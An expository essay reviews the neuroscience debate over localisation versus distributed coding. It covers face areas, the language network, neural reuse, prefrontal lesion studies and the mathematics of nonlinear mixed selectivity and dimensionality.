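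Kanwisher and colleagues scanned 15 people who were looking at faces and at common objects. In 12 of them, part of the fusiform gyrus, a ridge on the underside of the temporal lobe, was significantly more active for faces. This difference alone doesn't show that the region is specialised for faces, because faces may attract more attention than objects do, or the region may respond to anything alive. The researchers therefore ran further tests on each person's region, with five people per test. It responded more to faces than to scrambled faces, houses or hands. It still responded more to faces than to hands when people had to match each picture with the one before, a task that demands attention to both. Attention therefore doesn't explain the result well, and neither does a general response to living things, since hands are also alive and human.

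Researchers now call the scan that finds such a patch a functional localiser. *Multidimensional Feature Tuning in Category Selective Areas of Human Visual Cortex* (van Dyck, Hebart and Dobs, 2026) used data from a typical one. Participants saw blocks of eight grey pictures, each block showing faces, bodies, places, written characters or objects. The face area consisted of the voxels, or small cubes of tissue, in the relevant part of the brain that responded reliably more to faces than to everything else.

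Localising the area separately in each person matters because its exact position varies. If researchers average many brains, one person's face area may overlap with another's area for something else, and the average will seem to respond to both. The later tests also need fresh data. The voxels with the strongest response to faces are selected partly by chance, so using the same measurements to report how strongly they favour faces would exaggerate the preference.

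A localiser can only compare faces with the other things the experimenter thought to show. In their review *The Fusiform Face Area*, Kanwisher and Yovel (2006) conceded that some untested object, "say, armadillos", might activate a face area even more strongly than faces do.

### Face cells in monkeys

These scans could not show how many of the neurons in a face area prefer faces. To find out, Doris Tsao, Winrich Freiwald and colleagues (2006) used fMRI to locate the face patches of two macaques and lowered electrodes into the most prominent patch. They recorded 405 neurons while the animals looked at 96 pictures of faces, bodies, fruit, gadgets, hands and scrambled patterns.

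Ninety-seven per cent of the neurons that responded to any of the pictures were face-selective, meaning that their responses to faces and to other objects differed by at least a factor of two. Experimenters without a scan to guide them had never found a place where more than 20 to 30 per cent of neurons were face-selective. The 97 per cent includes some neurons that faces suppressed, and without those the figure is 90 per cent. Many of the cells also responded weakly to a few round objects, such as clocks and apples.

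*Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* reported lower figures from probe recordings. About 55 per cent of visually responsive cells in one face patch and 52 per cent in another preferred faces, by a fairly lenient criterion. The two experiments measured selectivity differently, so the numbers are not strictly comparable.

### Damage and stimulation

People with prosopagnosia cannot recognise faces, though they can still identify the same people by voice. When the condition follows brain damage, it usually comes with other difficulties, since lesions tend to be much larger than a face area. But Kanwisher and Yovel describe a few patients who lost the ability to recognise faces and had no detectable trouble recognising other objects.

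A patient known as CK had severe difficulty recognising objects but none recognising faces, which completes the double dissociation. However, the evidence comes from a handful of unusual people.

Electrodes can target smaller pieces of tissue. In *Face recognition in human extrastriate cortex*, Allison, Ginter and colleagues studied 24 patients with electrodes on the surface of their visual cortex. At small sites in and near the fusiform gyrus, faces evoked an electrical response that cars, butterflies and scrambled faces did not. Passing current through the same region often left patients briefly unable to name familiar faces. However, the patients may still have seen the faces normally and had trouble with memory or with finding words.

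Two single-patient studies provide strong evidence that activity in face-selective parts of the brain contributes to seeing faces and does not merely accompany it. Josef Parvizi and colleagues (2012) stimulated two face-selective sites in a man with epilepsy, who reported that the face of the person in front of him had changed into somebody else's. Objects in the room changed much less, and sham stimulation had no effect. Gerwin Schalk and colleagues (2017) stimulated face-selective sites in another patient, who then saw parts of faces on objects without faces, such as a box.

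Even so, the area may serve any kind of expert recognition, including telling faces apart, which most adults are expert at. *Interaction between perceptual and cognitive processing well acknowledged in perceptual expertise research* cites studies that link expertise with cars, birds, chess and Digimon cartoon characters to greater selectivity for those things in the face area.

Kanwisher and Yovel reply that patients can have either face recognition or expertise with objects without the other. CK, who had collected toy soldiers, lost the ability to tell them apart but could still recognise faces. Conversely, someone with lifelong prosopagnosia learned to distinguish "greebles", a family of invented objects, as well as anyone else. Kanwisher and Yovel also question the behavioural evidence. Turning a picture upside down impairs recognition of faces more than of most objects, and a well-known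 study from 1986 found a similar effect when dog experts looked at dogs. Nobody had published a replication in the following 20 years, and one careful attempt had failed. These are good reasons to think that recognising faces does not depend on a general mechanism for expertise, but they do not show that the face area fails to respond when a birdwatcher sees a warbler.

### Information outside the preferred region

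James Haxby and colleagues (2001) challenged the approach of asking which picture makes a region respond most. They scanned six people looking at faces, cats, houses, chairs, scissors, shoes, bottles and meaningless images, and examined the pattern of activity across many voxels of the ventral temporal cortex, on the underside of the brain.

Haxby and colleagues divided each person's scans into two halves and computed the average response pattern for each category in each half. They counted an identification as correct if, for example, the pattern for shoes in one half resembled the pattern for shoes in the other half more than the pattern for bottles. Accuracy was 96 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When they discarded the voxels that responded most strongly to either of the two categories being compared, accuracy was still 94 per cent. Patterns within a region that responded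 most strongly to one category also distinguished other categories from one another.

On this view, a pattern of strong and weak responses across a wide stretch of cortex represents a face, and the weak responses contribute to the representation. A face area is only the place where the responses to faces are strongest.

Kanwisher and Yovel answer by citing the monkey recordings. In the patch that Tsao and colleagues studied, the average response to anything other than a face was close to zero, so it could provide little information about shoes. A voxel in a human scan may combine signals from a face-selective patch and the tissue around it, and the information about shoes may come from the surrounding tissue. An experimenter can also decode information that the brain never uses.

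Neither reply fully undermines the result. Blurring can't explain why so much information remained after Haxby and colleagues removed the most responsive voxels, and the other reply establishes only that the information may go unused. The experiment shows convincingly that information about categories is widespread in this part of the brain. It does not show that damage anywhere in this area would impair face recognition equally, and the evidence from patients suggests that it would not.

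### Face cells that switch codes

Most of this argument depended on the assumption that a face cell does one thing. Yuelin Shi, Doris Tsao and colleagues cast doubt on that in March 2026, when they tested two theories about face patches in the monkey's inferotemporal cortex, the part of the temporal lobe that handles object recognition. According to the domain-general theory, face cells analyse every object in the same way and respond most to faces only because faces have the features that activate them most strongly. According to the domain-specific theory, they apply a special analysis only to faces.

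Shi and colleagues recorded from face patches in three monkeys while showing them up to 2,000 faces and 1,392 other objects for 150 milliseconds each. They fed the same pictures to an artificial network trained to classify objects and used its activity to describe each picture with 60 numbers, which made each picture a point in a 60-dimensional space. For each neuron, they looked for a preferred axis, the direction in this space along which its firing rate rises. They computed one axis from its responses to objects and another from its responses to faces. If a neuron encodes faces and other objects in the same way, the two axes should match.

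The axes for faces and objects did not match over the whole response. But when Shi and colleagues recomputed them in steps of a few milliseconds, the two were aligned between about 50 and 100 milliseconds after the picture appeared. The axis for faces then changed across the population in less than 20 milliseconds, while the axis for objects stayed the same. In one patch, 62 per cent of cells clearly reversed their preference along the main dimensions of the space.

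For example, suppose a neuron initially fires more for rounder things, so a melon excites it more than a banana and a round face more than a thin one. Because faces are rounder than most objects, this helps to detect them. After the switch, the thin face excites the neuron more than the round one, although the melon still excites it more than the banana. The neuron also begins to respond to a new feature, such as the distance between the eyes. Roundness is less useful for telling one face from another than for detecting faces.

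The recordings support this interpretation. Shi and colleagues trained a program to reconstruct faces from the neurons' activity. With enough neurons, late responses gave more recognisable reconstructions than early ones. A program trained on early responses failed completely on late ones, as expected if the code had changed. The population's activity also became more varied. Explaining 90 per cent of the variation in responses to faces took about 79 principal components (independent patterns of activity) early on and about 91 later.

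Strong firing alone does not cause the switch. Pictures of animal bodies with no visible face excited the cells more than some faces did, yet the code stayed the same. Some degraded faces triggered the switch even though they excited the cells only weakly.

So each theory was right about a different part of the response, and averaging over a fifth of a second would have blurred the two parts together. The result favours specialisation, because the later code is specific to faces. But Shi and colleagues also found weaker switches in many neurons outside the face patches, each for the kind of object the neuron preferred. Faces may therefore be an extreme case of something the inferotemporal cortex does generally. The monkeys were only looking at the pictures, so the experiment does not show whether they use the later code to recognise anyone.

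### Several features in one area

Van Dyck and colleagues (2026) used human fMRI to revisit the older debate over whether the brain represents faces in specialised areas or in widespread patterns of activity. They analysed scans of four people, each of whom had seen about 10,000 photographs of everyday scenes. Besides the fusiform face area, they studied one area that responds most strongly to bodies and another that responds most strongly to places.

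The study treated each voxel's response to a photograph as a sum of contributions from several hidden dimensions. A computer program worked out how strongly each photograph drove each dimension and how strongly each dimension affected each voxel. Another 38 people then looked at the photographs that scored highest on each dimension and described what they had in common.

In the face area, eight dimensions recurred across all four people, whereas a single dimension for faces should have been enough if the area responded only to faces. The most consistent dimension was for faces, and others were for bodies, groups of people and sports, as well as animals, food and text. The body area had 20 dimensions and the place area had 10.

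Van Dyck and colleagues tested whether the extra dimensions came from voxels at the edges of the face area, which prefer faces only slightly. They found that the voxels with the strongest preferences were not tuned to substantially fewer dimensions than the rest. Blurring could still explain the extra dimensions, because each voxel was 1.8 millimetres wide and the text dimension extended from the face area into a neighbouring area that prefers written words. Most dimensions also formed separate clusters within an area, as would be expected if it contained several smaller specialised patches. fMRI cannot show whether single neurons within a patch fall into groups.

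The dimensions found in the face area also predicted responses in body areas, and vice versa. Van Dyck and colleagues conclude that the face area is a real cluster within larger maps of features that cover much of the visual cortex. This description is incomplete, since the eight dimensions accounted for only about a third of the variation in the face area's responses, but it explains how Kanwisher and Haxby could both have reported something true.

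### A network for language

Language is a harder test of specialisation because it seems to involve memory, attention and reasoning. The neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues (2010) designed a localiser for it, which researchers have since adapted for artificial language models. People read sentences and lists of pronounceable non-words, which lack the grammar and meaning of sentences. The voxels that respond more to sentences form a network in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left.

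Fedorenko, Michael Behr and Kanwisher (2011) then measured how these regions responded to other tasks that researchers had linked to them: arithmetic, working memory, suppressing a habitual response, and music. The regions responded little or not at all. Saima Malik-Moraleda and colleagues (2022) found the same network in speakers of 45 languages from 12 families.

Earlier scans had often shown language and other tasks activating the same places, especially Broca's area. Fedorenko, John Duncan and Kanwisher (2012) explained much of this overlap by analysing each person's scans separately. They found two neighbouring regions within Broca's area, one that responded to language and one that responded to almost any difficult task. The positions of these regions vary slightly from person to person, so averaging across a group merges them.

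Studies of patients provide independent support. Rosemary Varley and colleagues (2005) studied three men with large lesions of the left hemisphere and severe problems with grammar. The men could not reliably tell who did what in a sentence like "the lion killed the man", but they could solve both 59 − 13 and 13 − 59, where order also matters. Elizabeth Warrington (1982) had reported the opposite pattern in a doctor who struggled with simple sums after a brain haemorrhage, although his speech had recovered. Surgeons also find small sites where an electric current stops a patient from naming pictures. George Ojemann and colleagues (1989) mapped such sites in 117 patients and found that they often covered only one or two square centimetres and that their positions varied greatly between people. Naming is only one part of language, but this variation is another good reason to locate regions separately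 in each person.

The language network is a module only in a loose sense, because it consists of several regions and understanding a conversation also requires knowledge from outside it. The evidence indicates that these regions are much more involved in language than in anything else researchers have tested.

### Regions that serve many tasks

Michael Anderson thinks that face areas and language networks give a misleading impression of the cortex as a whole. In *Neural Reuse* (2010), he argued that evolution and learning usually put existing circuits to new uses instead of building new ones. He examined 1,469 fMRI experiments in 11 domains, including vision, emotion, language and mathematics. When he divided the cortex into 66 regions, a typical region was active in nine of the 11 domains. When he divided it into 998 smaller regions, the average was still more than four domains.

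If new abilities reuse old parts of the brain, recent ones should draw on more scattered regions, because more useful parts were available in more places when they evolved. Anderson also tested this prediction with language, a recent ability, and found that the regions active in language tasks were more scattered than those for vision or attention.

Fedorenko's work on Broca's area suggests how such counts can mislead. Most of the experiments reported averages over groups of people, which can easily make two neighbouring regions with different jobs look like one region that does both. This is a serious objection to the exact numbers, but it probably does not explain all the overlap. One region in Broca's area responds to almost any difficult task, so it has many uses itself.

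A region could also serve many tasks while performing a single operation, just as a kitchen knife is used in hundreds of recipes but always to cut. A region that put things in order, for example, might contribute to grammar, music and planning a journey. Anderson's data are counts of tasks, so they are compatible with regions specialised in this way. But we would then have to describe a region's job as something like "ordering" rather than "language", which is a large concession for anyone who expects the brain to divide along the lines of everyday abilities.

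In *The tip of the iceberg*, Stephanie Noble and colleagues (2024) argue that brain maps look localised largely because studies are too small to detect anything except the strongest effects. By a rough calculation, a study of 20 people that allows a one in a thousand chance of a false alarm at each voxel will usually miss an effect unless its average is about as large as the typical variation between people. A study of 500 can detect an effect a fifth of that size, so its map will show effects in many more places even though the brains are no different.

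Javier Gonzalez-Castillo and colleagues (2012) scanned three people 100 times each during a simple visual task with a flickering pattern, and found responses linked to the task in more than 95 per cent of the brain. People also become more alert during such a task, prepare a response and press a button, so the result doesn't show that 95 per cent of the brain is devoted to looking at the pattern.

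Noble and colleagues are right that an uncoloured part of a brain map is not evidence of inactivity. Defenders of localisation can accept this, because their claim concerns how much more a region responds to one thing than to others, and what happens when the region stops working. Many weak effects might still matter together, and neither a localiser nor a lesion in one place is a good way to test this.

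### Sensory areas and prefrontal cortex

Specialisation seems to weaken with distance from the senses. Siegel, Buschman and Miller (2015), in *Cortical information flow during flexible sensorimotor decisions*, recorded from six areas of the monkey cortex at once. Two were visual areas with well-known specialities, the middle temporal area (MT) for motion and V4 for colour. The others were the inferior temporal cortex, LIP, the prefrontal cortex and the frontal eye fields, which help to control eye movements. A cue told the monkeys whether to judge the colour or the motion of a cloud of dots.

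Scott Brincat, Siegel and colleagues (2018) used recordings from this task to separate what the monkeys saw from how they classified it. The dots could drift in many directions, for example, but the monkeys only had to decide between "up" and "down". MT carried more information about the exact motion and V4 more about the exact colour, in line with the traditional map, but information about categories did not follow that map. According to the Picower Institute's *From seeing to judging*, most of the areas took part in categorising colour, including ones that neuroscientists had considered specialised for motion.

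Earl Miller, the senior researcher, said in MIT News that "the cortex is not modular". He added that different parts do different kinds of processing, but that this is "more of a matter of emphasis". The second remark is easier to defend than the first. Kanwisher requires only a strong enough emphasis to call an area specialised, and MT's emphasis on motion was still present in these data.

The signals about colour categories in MT, a motion area, may also have come from other areas. Siegel and colleagues found that information about the task flowed from frontal and parietal cortex back to the visual areas, and that signals about the monkey's choice spread to them too. MT might therefore receive signals about a colour decision without helping to make it. Recordings alone cannot rule this out, so an experimenter would have to silence MT and see whether the monkey's judgements of colour got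 worse.

Wang, Eichert and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal gradients unify local and global cortical organization*, found a similar difference between sensory and other areas in people. They compared 228 areas of the human cortex by their tissue, physical connections and how their activity rises and falls together. The areas for sensation and movement differed most from the rest. The least distinctive areas were in the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain, and in parts of the frontal and temporal lobes. Distinctiveness also tended to be higher where the scanner's signal was steadier, so some of the difference may come from the measurement. But points within an area were much more alike than points in different areas, which suggests that the borders are useful even though the cortex also changes gradually.

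Localisation has the fewest supporters when it comes to the prefrontal cortex, but the neuroscientists Erin Rich and Bruno Averbeck have argued for keeping the idea there too. Some of the best evidence for their view comes from lesions. Rebecca Dias, Trevor Robbins and Angela Roberts (1996) trained marmosets to choose between patterns made of shapes and lines. Damage to the lateral prefrontal cortex, on the side, made it hard for the animals to stop attending to shapes and start attending to lines, but they could still learn that a previously wrong shape was now the right one. Damage to the orbitofrontal cortex impaired this relearning but not the shift of attention.

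Peter Rudebeck and colleagues (2017) found another double dissociation in macaques. Monkeys with orbitofrontal damage kept choosing a food after they had eaten their fill of it, but could track how likely each choice was to bring a reward. Monkeys with damage further to the side, in the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, had trouble tracking these likelihoods but adjusted their choices normally after eating their fill of a food. If every part of the prefrontal cortex did the same work, the location of the damage should not have mattered in this way.

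Unlike recognising faces, however, shifting attention or updating the value of a reward can involve any shape, sound or food. In Fodor's terms, the areas that do this work resemble horizontal faculties more than modules, even if each has its own place in the brain.

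## The case that neurons mix variables for a computational reason

Lesion studies show that different parts of the prefrontal cortex have different functions, but single neurons there rarely seem to have only one. One neuron may respond to an object only when it comes first in a sequence, while its neighbour responds to a different object only under one rule. Researchers used to treat such cells as a nuisance, and Tye, Miller and colleagues (2024) recall in *Mixed selectivity* that someone at a major meeting accused one of them of "turning cortex into a bowl of porridge".

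Mattia Rigotti, Stefano Fusi, Earl Miller and others argue that nonlinear mixing is useful because it puts information into a form that downstream neurons can use in many more ways. They were partly motivated by a capacity problem. When researchers train a monkey on a demanding task, about 40 per cent of randomly sampled prefrontal neurons take part in it. Fusi and colleagues point out that if each of these neurons had only one role, the monkey would run out of prefrontal neurons after two or three tasks. This does not show that neurons mix variables within a task, since they could change roles between tasks. The main argument for mixing is mathematical, and a small example can explain it.

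### Two variables and four conditions

The retina contains all the visual information a person needs to recognise a face, but no simple circuit could extract it from the retina's activity. The theory is therefore about whether information is easy to use. The standard test is whether a linear readout can extract it. A linear readout is a downstream neuron that multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and responds if the total exceeds a threshold. Real neurons can perform at least these operations.

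Tye and colleagues use the example of a mouse that learns from other mice what is safe to eat. In a simplified version, the mouse smells either banana or strawberry on another mouse's breath and later finds one of these fruits. It should eat the fruit only if it matches the smell.

Let *C* stand for the smell and *S* for the fruit, with 0 for banana and 1 for strawberry. Suppose one neuron with pure selectivity fires at rate *C* and another at rate *S*, in arbitrary units. The four possible conditions are the points (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are the corners of a square.

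There are 16 possible combinations of these conditions that a readout neuron could respond to. A linear readout can produce 14 of them, those in which a straight line separates the points that should make it respond from the points that should not. In two of these it responds to every corner or to none, in eight it responds to a single corner or to every corner but one, and in four it responds to the two corners along one side of the square.

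The mouse needs the other two selections, which consist of opposite corners. Smell and fruit match at (0, 0) and (1, 1) and differ at (0, 1) and (1, 0). The diagonals of a square cross at its centre, so any weighted sum has the same average over the matches as over the mismatches. If the sum exceeds the threshold for both matches, it must also exceed it for at least one mismatch. A readout of these two neurons can therefore detect strawberries but not matches, although the neurons carry all the information about smell and fruit.

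Linear mixing does not help. If the two neurons instead fire at *C* + *S* and 1 + *S* − *C*, the matches move to (0, 1) and (2, 1), and the mismatches to (1, 0) and (1, 2). The four points form a larger square turned by 45 degrees, with the matches still at opposite corners. With more neurons, linear mixing can also tilt or stretch the figure, but the figure always stays flat.

Suppose we add a third neuron to the original pair, and it fires at 1 − *C* × *S*. It is active except when both smell and fruit are strawberry.

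| Smell | Fruit | *C* | *S* | Third neuron | *C* + *S* + 2 × third neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | Banana | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Banana | Strawberry | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Strawberry | Banana | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Strawberry | Strawberry | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

A readout that computes the sum in the last column and has a threshold of 2.5 responds only to mismatches. Reversing the signs of its weights and threshold makes it respond only to matches. The third neuron moves one corner of the square out of the plane, so the four points form a tetrahedron, a pyramid with a triangular base. A flat cut can separate any of the 16 possible selections of its corners from the rest.

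The brain could easily produce neurons that mix variables nonlinearly. A cell that adds up its inputs and fires only above a threshold does this, and Fusi and colleagues note that random connections create a variety of mixtures very efficiently. Tye and colleagues trace the idea to Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early artificial network that had a layer of randomly connected units for this purpose.

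### From four conditions to many

The share of selections that a linear readout of purely selective neurons can produce falls quickly as variables are added. With two variables of two values each, it can produce 14 of 16. Three such variables give eight conditions and 256 selections, of which it can produce only 104. With four, it can produce 1,882 of 65,536, which is less than 3 per cent.

The number of possible selections depends on dimensionality, which Fusi and colleagues define as the number of axes needed to locate all the points. In their calculations they add one for the points' distance from the origin, so the flat square has three dimensions and the tetrahedron has four. With enough neurons, the maximum dimensionality always equals the number of conditions.

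Suppose a task has *n* variables with *k* values each, giving *k*^*n* conditions. Neurons with pure or linear mixed selectivity contribute at most *k* − 1 dimensions per variable, so together they reach at most *n*(*k* − 1) + 1 dimensions. For four variables with five values each, that is 17 dimensions out of a possible 625.

To fill this gap, neurons must differ from one another as well as mix variables nonlinearly. A thousand copies of the third neuron in the mouse example would add no more dimensions than one. Whether neurons with different mixtures fall into groups is a separate question.

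Noise makes dimensionality hard to measure. Random variation can move the corners of a flat square slightly out of the plane, so that a readout seems to separate them in a way that fails when the experimenter repeats the conditions. Researchers therefore train a readout on some trials and test it on others. Rigotti and colleagues counted how many ways of dividing the conditions into two groups passed this test, and estimated dimensionality as the base-2 logarithm of that number.

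Later work often uses a related measure called shattering dimensionality, after the machine-learning term for separating a set of points in every possible way. *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) defines it as the average accuracy of a linear readout over every way of dividing the conditions into two equal groups. Eight conditions allow 35 such divisions. The measure ranges from about 0.5 (chance) to 1, so it is not a number of dimensions, despite its name.

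### Remembering two objects in order

Rigotti and colleagues (2013) tested the theory on recordings from two monkeys that had to remember a pair of objects. In each trial, the monkey saw one of four objects, waited, saw one of the remaining three and waited again. It was then tested on either recognition or recall, with the type of test fixed within each block of 100 to 150 trials. For recognition, the monkey saw another sequence and released a bar if it matched the first. For recall, it saw three objects at once and had to look at the two it remembered, in the right order. The two kinds of test, four possible first objects and three possible second objects gave 24 conditions.

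The researchers analysed 237 neurons from area 46 of the prefrontal cortex, many of which mixed variables nonlinearly. One neuron, for example, responded mostly to objects A and D when they came second, but only after object C in recall blocks.

A readout of the whole population could identify each object and the kind of test, recognition or recall, with almost perfect accuracy. To see how much of this depended on ordinary selectivity, Rigotti and colleagues added noise to the data so that each neuron's average rate was the same for both tests, while keeping the differences between individual conditions. After this change, no neuron was selective for the kind of test by the usual criterion.

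The population still carried this information. A neuron might fire more during recall for some pairs of objects and less for others, and these differences cancel in its average. Because the pattern varies from neuron to neuron, the neurons together can still reveal the kind of test on most trials. Accuracy in identifying the test started at chance early in the trial and rose as the monkey had more objects to remember. The researchers got similar results for the identity of each object.

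The estimated dimensionality also reached its maximum of 24, the number of conditions, during the wait after the second object. At that dimensionality, a linear readout could assign the conditions to two classes in any of about 17 million ways. Simulated neurons with pure selectivity and the same amount of noise gave fewer than eight dimensions. Most of the recorded neurons responded in many conditions, so the researchers ruled out the possibility that the dimensionality was 24 because each neuron responded to only one condition.

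The exact figure is uncertain because the researchers had to combine neurons recorded at different times and added artificial neurons, which they made by swapping the object labels in the responses of real ones. But they checked that the swapping did not create extra dimensions, and the difference between 24 and eight is too large for small errors to explain.

To compare correct and error trials, Rigotti and colleagues could use only the recall task, where the monkeys made enough mistakes to analyse. This left 12 conditions and 121 neurons. Dimensionality was close to 12 when the monkeys answered correctly but dropped sharply when they made an error. A readout could identify both objects equally well on correct and error trials, so the monkeys had apparently not forgotten what they had seen. The drop disappeared when the researchers removed the nonlinear part of each neuron's response, but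 remained when they removed the linear part.

This is good evidence that nonlinear mixing is related to performing the task, but not that weaker mixing caused the errors, because a lapse of attention could have produced both. Rigotti and colleagues suggested that signals unrelated to the task may have disrupted the mixing, and calculated that strongly nonlinear neurons are more sensitive to such signals than purely selective ones.

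A monkey needs only a few of the 17 million selections that its neural code supports. The proposed advantage of this extra capacity is that the animal can learn a new task by changing the weights of a readout, without changing the code. Tye and colleagues think this matters most for an animal that has to switch between many tasks, or for neurons that receive little information about which task they will serve.

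### The cost of mixing

A code that separates every condition from every other can generalise poorly to new ones. Someone who has learned to recognise red circles and red triangles should also be able to tell a blue circle from a blue triangle. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* uses this example to explain cross-condition generalisation. Researchers train a readout to distinguish the shapes using only red ones, then test it on blue ones. If the activity patterns for the four combinations of colour and shape form the corners of a flat square, the readout works on the blue shapes without further training, because changing the shape moves the activity in the same direction whatever the colour.

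In the mouse's tetrahedron, a readout trained in one condition can fail in another. Suppose a readout is trained to tell strawberries from bananas only after the smell of strawberry. The second neuron then fires at 1 for a strawberry and 0 for a banana, and the third neuron does the reverse, so the readout might reasonably signal a strawberry when the second fires more than the third. But after the smell of banana, the third neuron fires at 1 for both fruits. A strawberry now makes the two neurons fire equally, which leaves the readout at its threshold and unable to classify the fruit.

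The problem disappears if the third neuron fires at 0.5 instead of 1. The best readout trained after the smell of strawberry then gets all four conditions right. The points still form a tetrahedron, so a readout can still detect matches. But the gap between matches and mismatches shrinks by about 40 per cent, so noise will cause more mistakes. A slightly bent square can therefore offer much of the flexibility of strong mixing and much of the generalisation of a flat code. If each condition instead has its own random pattern of activity, a readout trained on some conditions does no better than chance on the rest.

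Bernardi and colleagues found a compromise of this kind in monkeys. The animals saw one of four images and had to release a button or keep holding it. Correct responses earned a drink for two of the images and nothing for the others. After 50 to 70 trials, the correct responses and rewards changed for all four images without any signal. Once the monkeys had experienced the change with one image, they performed above chance on images they had not yet seen since the change. They had evidently learned that there were two contexts, each with its own rules.

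The researchers recorded 1,378 neurons from the hippocampus, which is important for memory, and from two frontal areas, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex. In all three areas, just before a new image appeared, a readout trained to identify the context in some conditions could also identify it in others. The same was true of whether the previous trial had brought a reward. Yet shattering dimensionality was between 0.70 and 0.75, so a readout could make most of the 35 divisions to some extent.

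Bernardi and colleagues simulated a perfectly regular code to check whether it could explain both results. They placed the eight conditions at the corners of a box and adjusted its sides until generalisation was as good as in the monkeys. Shattering dimensionality was always lower in the simulations than in the real data. The brain's code therefore seems to resemble a distorted box.

The compromise also changed from moment to moment. After an image appeared, a decoder trained on examples of every condition could identify the context from activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with about 90 per cent accuracy, but generalisation to new conditions had fallen to chance. Ordinary decoding alone would not have revealed this change, so Bernardi and colleagues recommend measuring both decoding accuracy and generalisation.

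They also found that generalisation about context was worse before the monkeys made an error, by about 11 percentage points in the hippocampus and seven in the frontal areas. Ordinary decoding of context also fell, by five to seven points on average, but it varied too much for the fall to be statistically significant. The results therefore link errors to a less regular code, but they do not show that the information about context was intact.

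Some evidence for the trade-off comes from an intervention. In *Cerebellar output shapes cortical preparatory activity during motor adaptation*, high-frequency electrical stimulation raised the dimensionality of cortical activity before a movement, and generalisation got worse. The extra dimensions seem to have reflected lost structure rather than useful mixing, so high dimensionality does not always mean that a brain area is working well.

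### Mixing as protection against noise

Neurons may mix variables for reliability as well as flexibility. In *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020) argue that mixing protects information against the unreliability of single neurons, even if no readout needs the combinations.

Suppose an object is either red or blue and either square or round. In a pure code, a red square activates two neurons, one for red and one for square. Changing the colour silences the "red" neuron and activates the "blue" one. In a fully mixed code, a red square activates a single "red square" neuron, and changing the colour silences it and activates the "blue square" neuron. Two neurons change their activity in either case, so the patterns for a red square and a blue square are equally far apart in both codes. But the mixed code needs only one active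 neuron instead of two. If it used the same energy as the pure code, its patterns would be further apart and noise would be less likely to turn one into another.

Johnston and colleagues generalised this to objects with *K* features, encoded by neurons that each respond to a combination of *O* of them. They measured energy as the sum of the neurons' squared firing rates. The squared distance between the two most similar patterns, divided by the energy, is 2*O*/*K*, so it rises steadily with the amount of mixing. In their simulations, the best mixed codes produced several orders of magnitude fewer errors than pure codes for the same energy.

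Full mixing needs far more neurons, though. For six features with ten values each, a pure code needs 60 neurons, a code for pairs of features needs 1,500 and a fully mixed code needs a million. Even when Johnston and colleagues included the energy it takes to keep idle neurons alive, some mixing was usually worthwhile, but the best amount was often between none and full mixing.

Mixing also affects the kind of mistakes the brain makes. In a fully mixed code, every pattern of activity is equally far from every other, so a line tilted at 90 degrees is as likely to be mistaken for one at 180 degrees as for one at 100, even though the smaller error would usually do less harm. Neurons that respond to a range of similar values reduce this problem but make errors more frequent overall. Johnston and colleagues also describe research on bats, whose brains track the direction of the head both horizontally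 and vertically. The bats rely more on mixed neurons during rapid manoeuvres, when there is little time to average out noise, and more on pure ones during long flights.

Johnston and colleagues reanalysed recordings from area LIP to test whether the brain mixes variables it has no need to combine. The monkeys had to classify the direction of moving dots and, on some trials, make an eye movement unrelated to the classification. Of 61 neurons, 40 were selective for the category or the eye movement separately, and 31 were selective for particular combinations of the two (some were both). The need for flexibility in this task cannot explain those combinations, but the need for reliability might. The combinations could also be a by-product of the way neurons are connected. Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that random connections and ordinary learning rules would both produce mixed selectivity.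 The usefulness of mixing therefore does not establish that evolution or learning favoured it for that reason.

### How common mixing is

Tye and colleagues now call mixed selectivity "ubiquitous". They hold that pure selectivity is the exception in the cortex and is most common where signals enter from the senses or leave to control the muscles. Researchers continue to find new examples of mixed selectivity outside the prefrontal cortex. Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, recorded from people using a joystick to chase prey on a screen. Neurons in the hippocampus responded to mixtures of the player's position, the positions of the prey and a predator, and where the player was looking.

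Still, the claim that mixed selectivity is "ubiquitous" is weaker than it sounds, because a neuron counts as mixed if two independent variables reliably affect it, even if one has a much stronger effect. A face cell that responds slightly more when the animal expects a reward would count, though it would still be useful to call it a face cell. Linear mixing also counts, although it adds no dimensions beyond those that pure neurons provide. The evidence supports the claim well for many cortical neurons, but it does not show that most of the cortex has the kind of code Rigotti and colleagues found.

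Tye and colleagues also describe places where specialisation seems to work better. Some neurons in the amygdala respond to pleasant events and others to unpleasant ones, largely regardless of context. Specialised neurons can use less energy than linear mixed neurons that carry the same information, and the brain rarely needs flexibility in responding to something like pain.

The brain also could not mix everything. Twenty variables with two values each have more than a million combinations, and a code with the maximum dimensionality would need at least that many neurons. If the variables belong to two separate tasks with ten variables each, and are mixed only within each task, about 2,000 neurons are enough. Tye and colleagues suggest that rhythms in the brain's electrical activity, and chemicals such as dopamine, select which variables are mixed at a given moment. This would require far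 fewer neurons, but it would also be partly modular, because the brain would have to keep the variables of different tasks apart.

### Can activity be both high- and low-dimensional?

The finding that prefrontal activity has as many dimensions as a task allows seems to contradict much other research. From the early 2000s, researchers who recorded dozens or hundreds of neurons often found that a few patterns explained most of the population's activity. Later recordings from many more neurons in mice suggested instead that nearly every neuron adds something. In *Dimensionality—neuroscience's red herring?*, Perich (2026) argues that these results probably do not conflict, because researchers use "dimensionality" to mean several different quantities.

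Perich gives the example of a sheet of paper folded into an origami crane. The sheet is intrinsically two-dimensional because two numbers specify any point on it, but the crane takes up three dimensions, and you need the third to describe its wings. Researchers who recorded more than a hundred grid cells, which help rats keep track of where they are, found something similar. The cells' activity mostly stayed within about six dimensions, and within those six it lay on a doughnut-shaped surface, which is two-dimensional.

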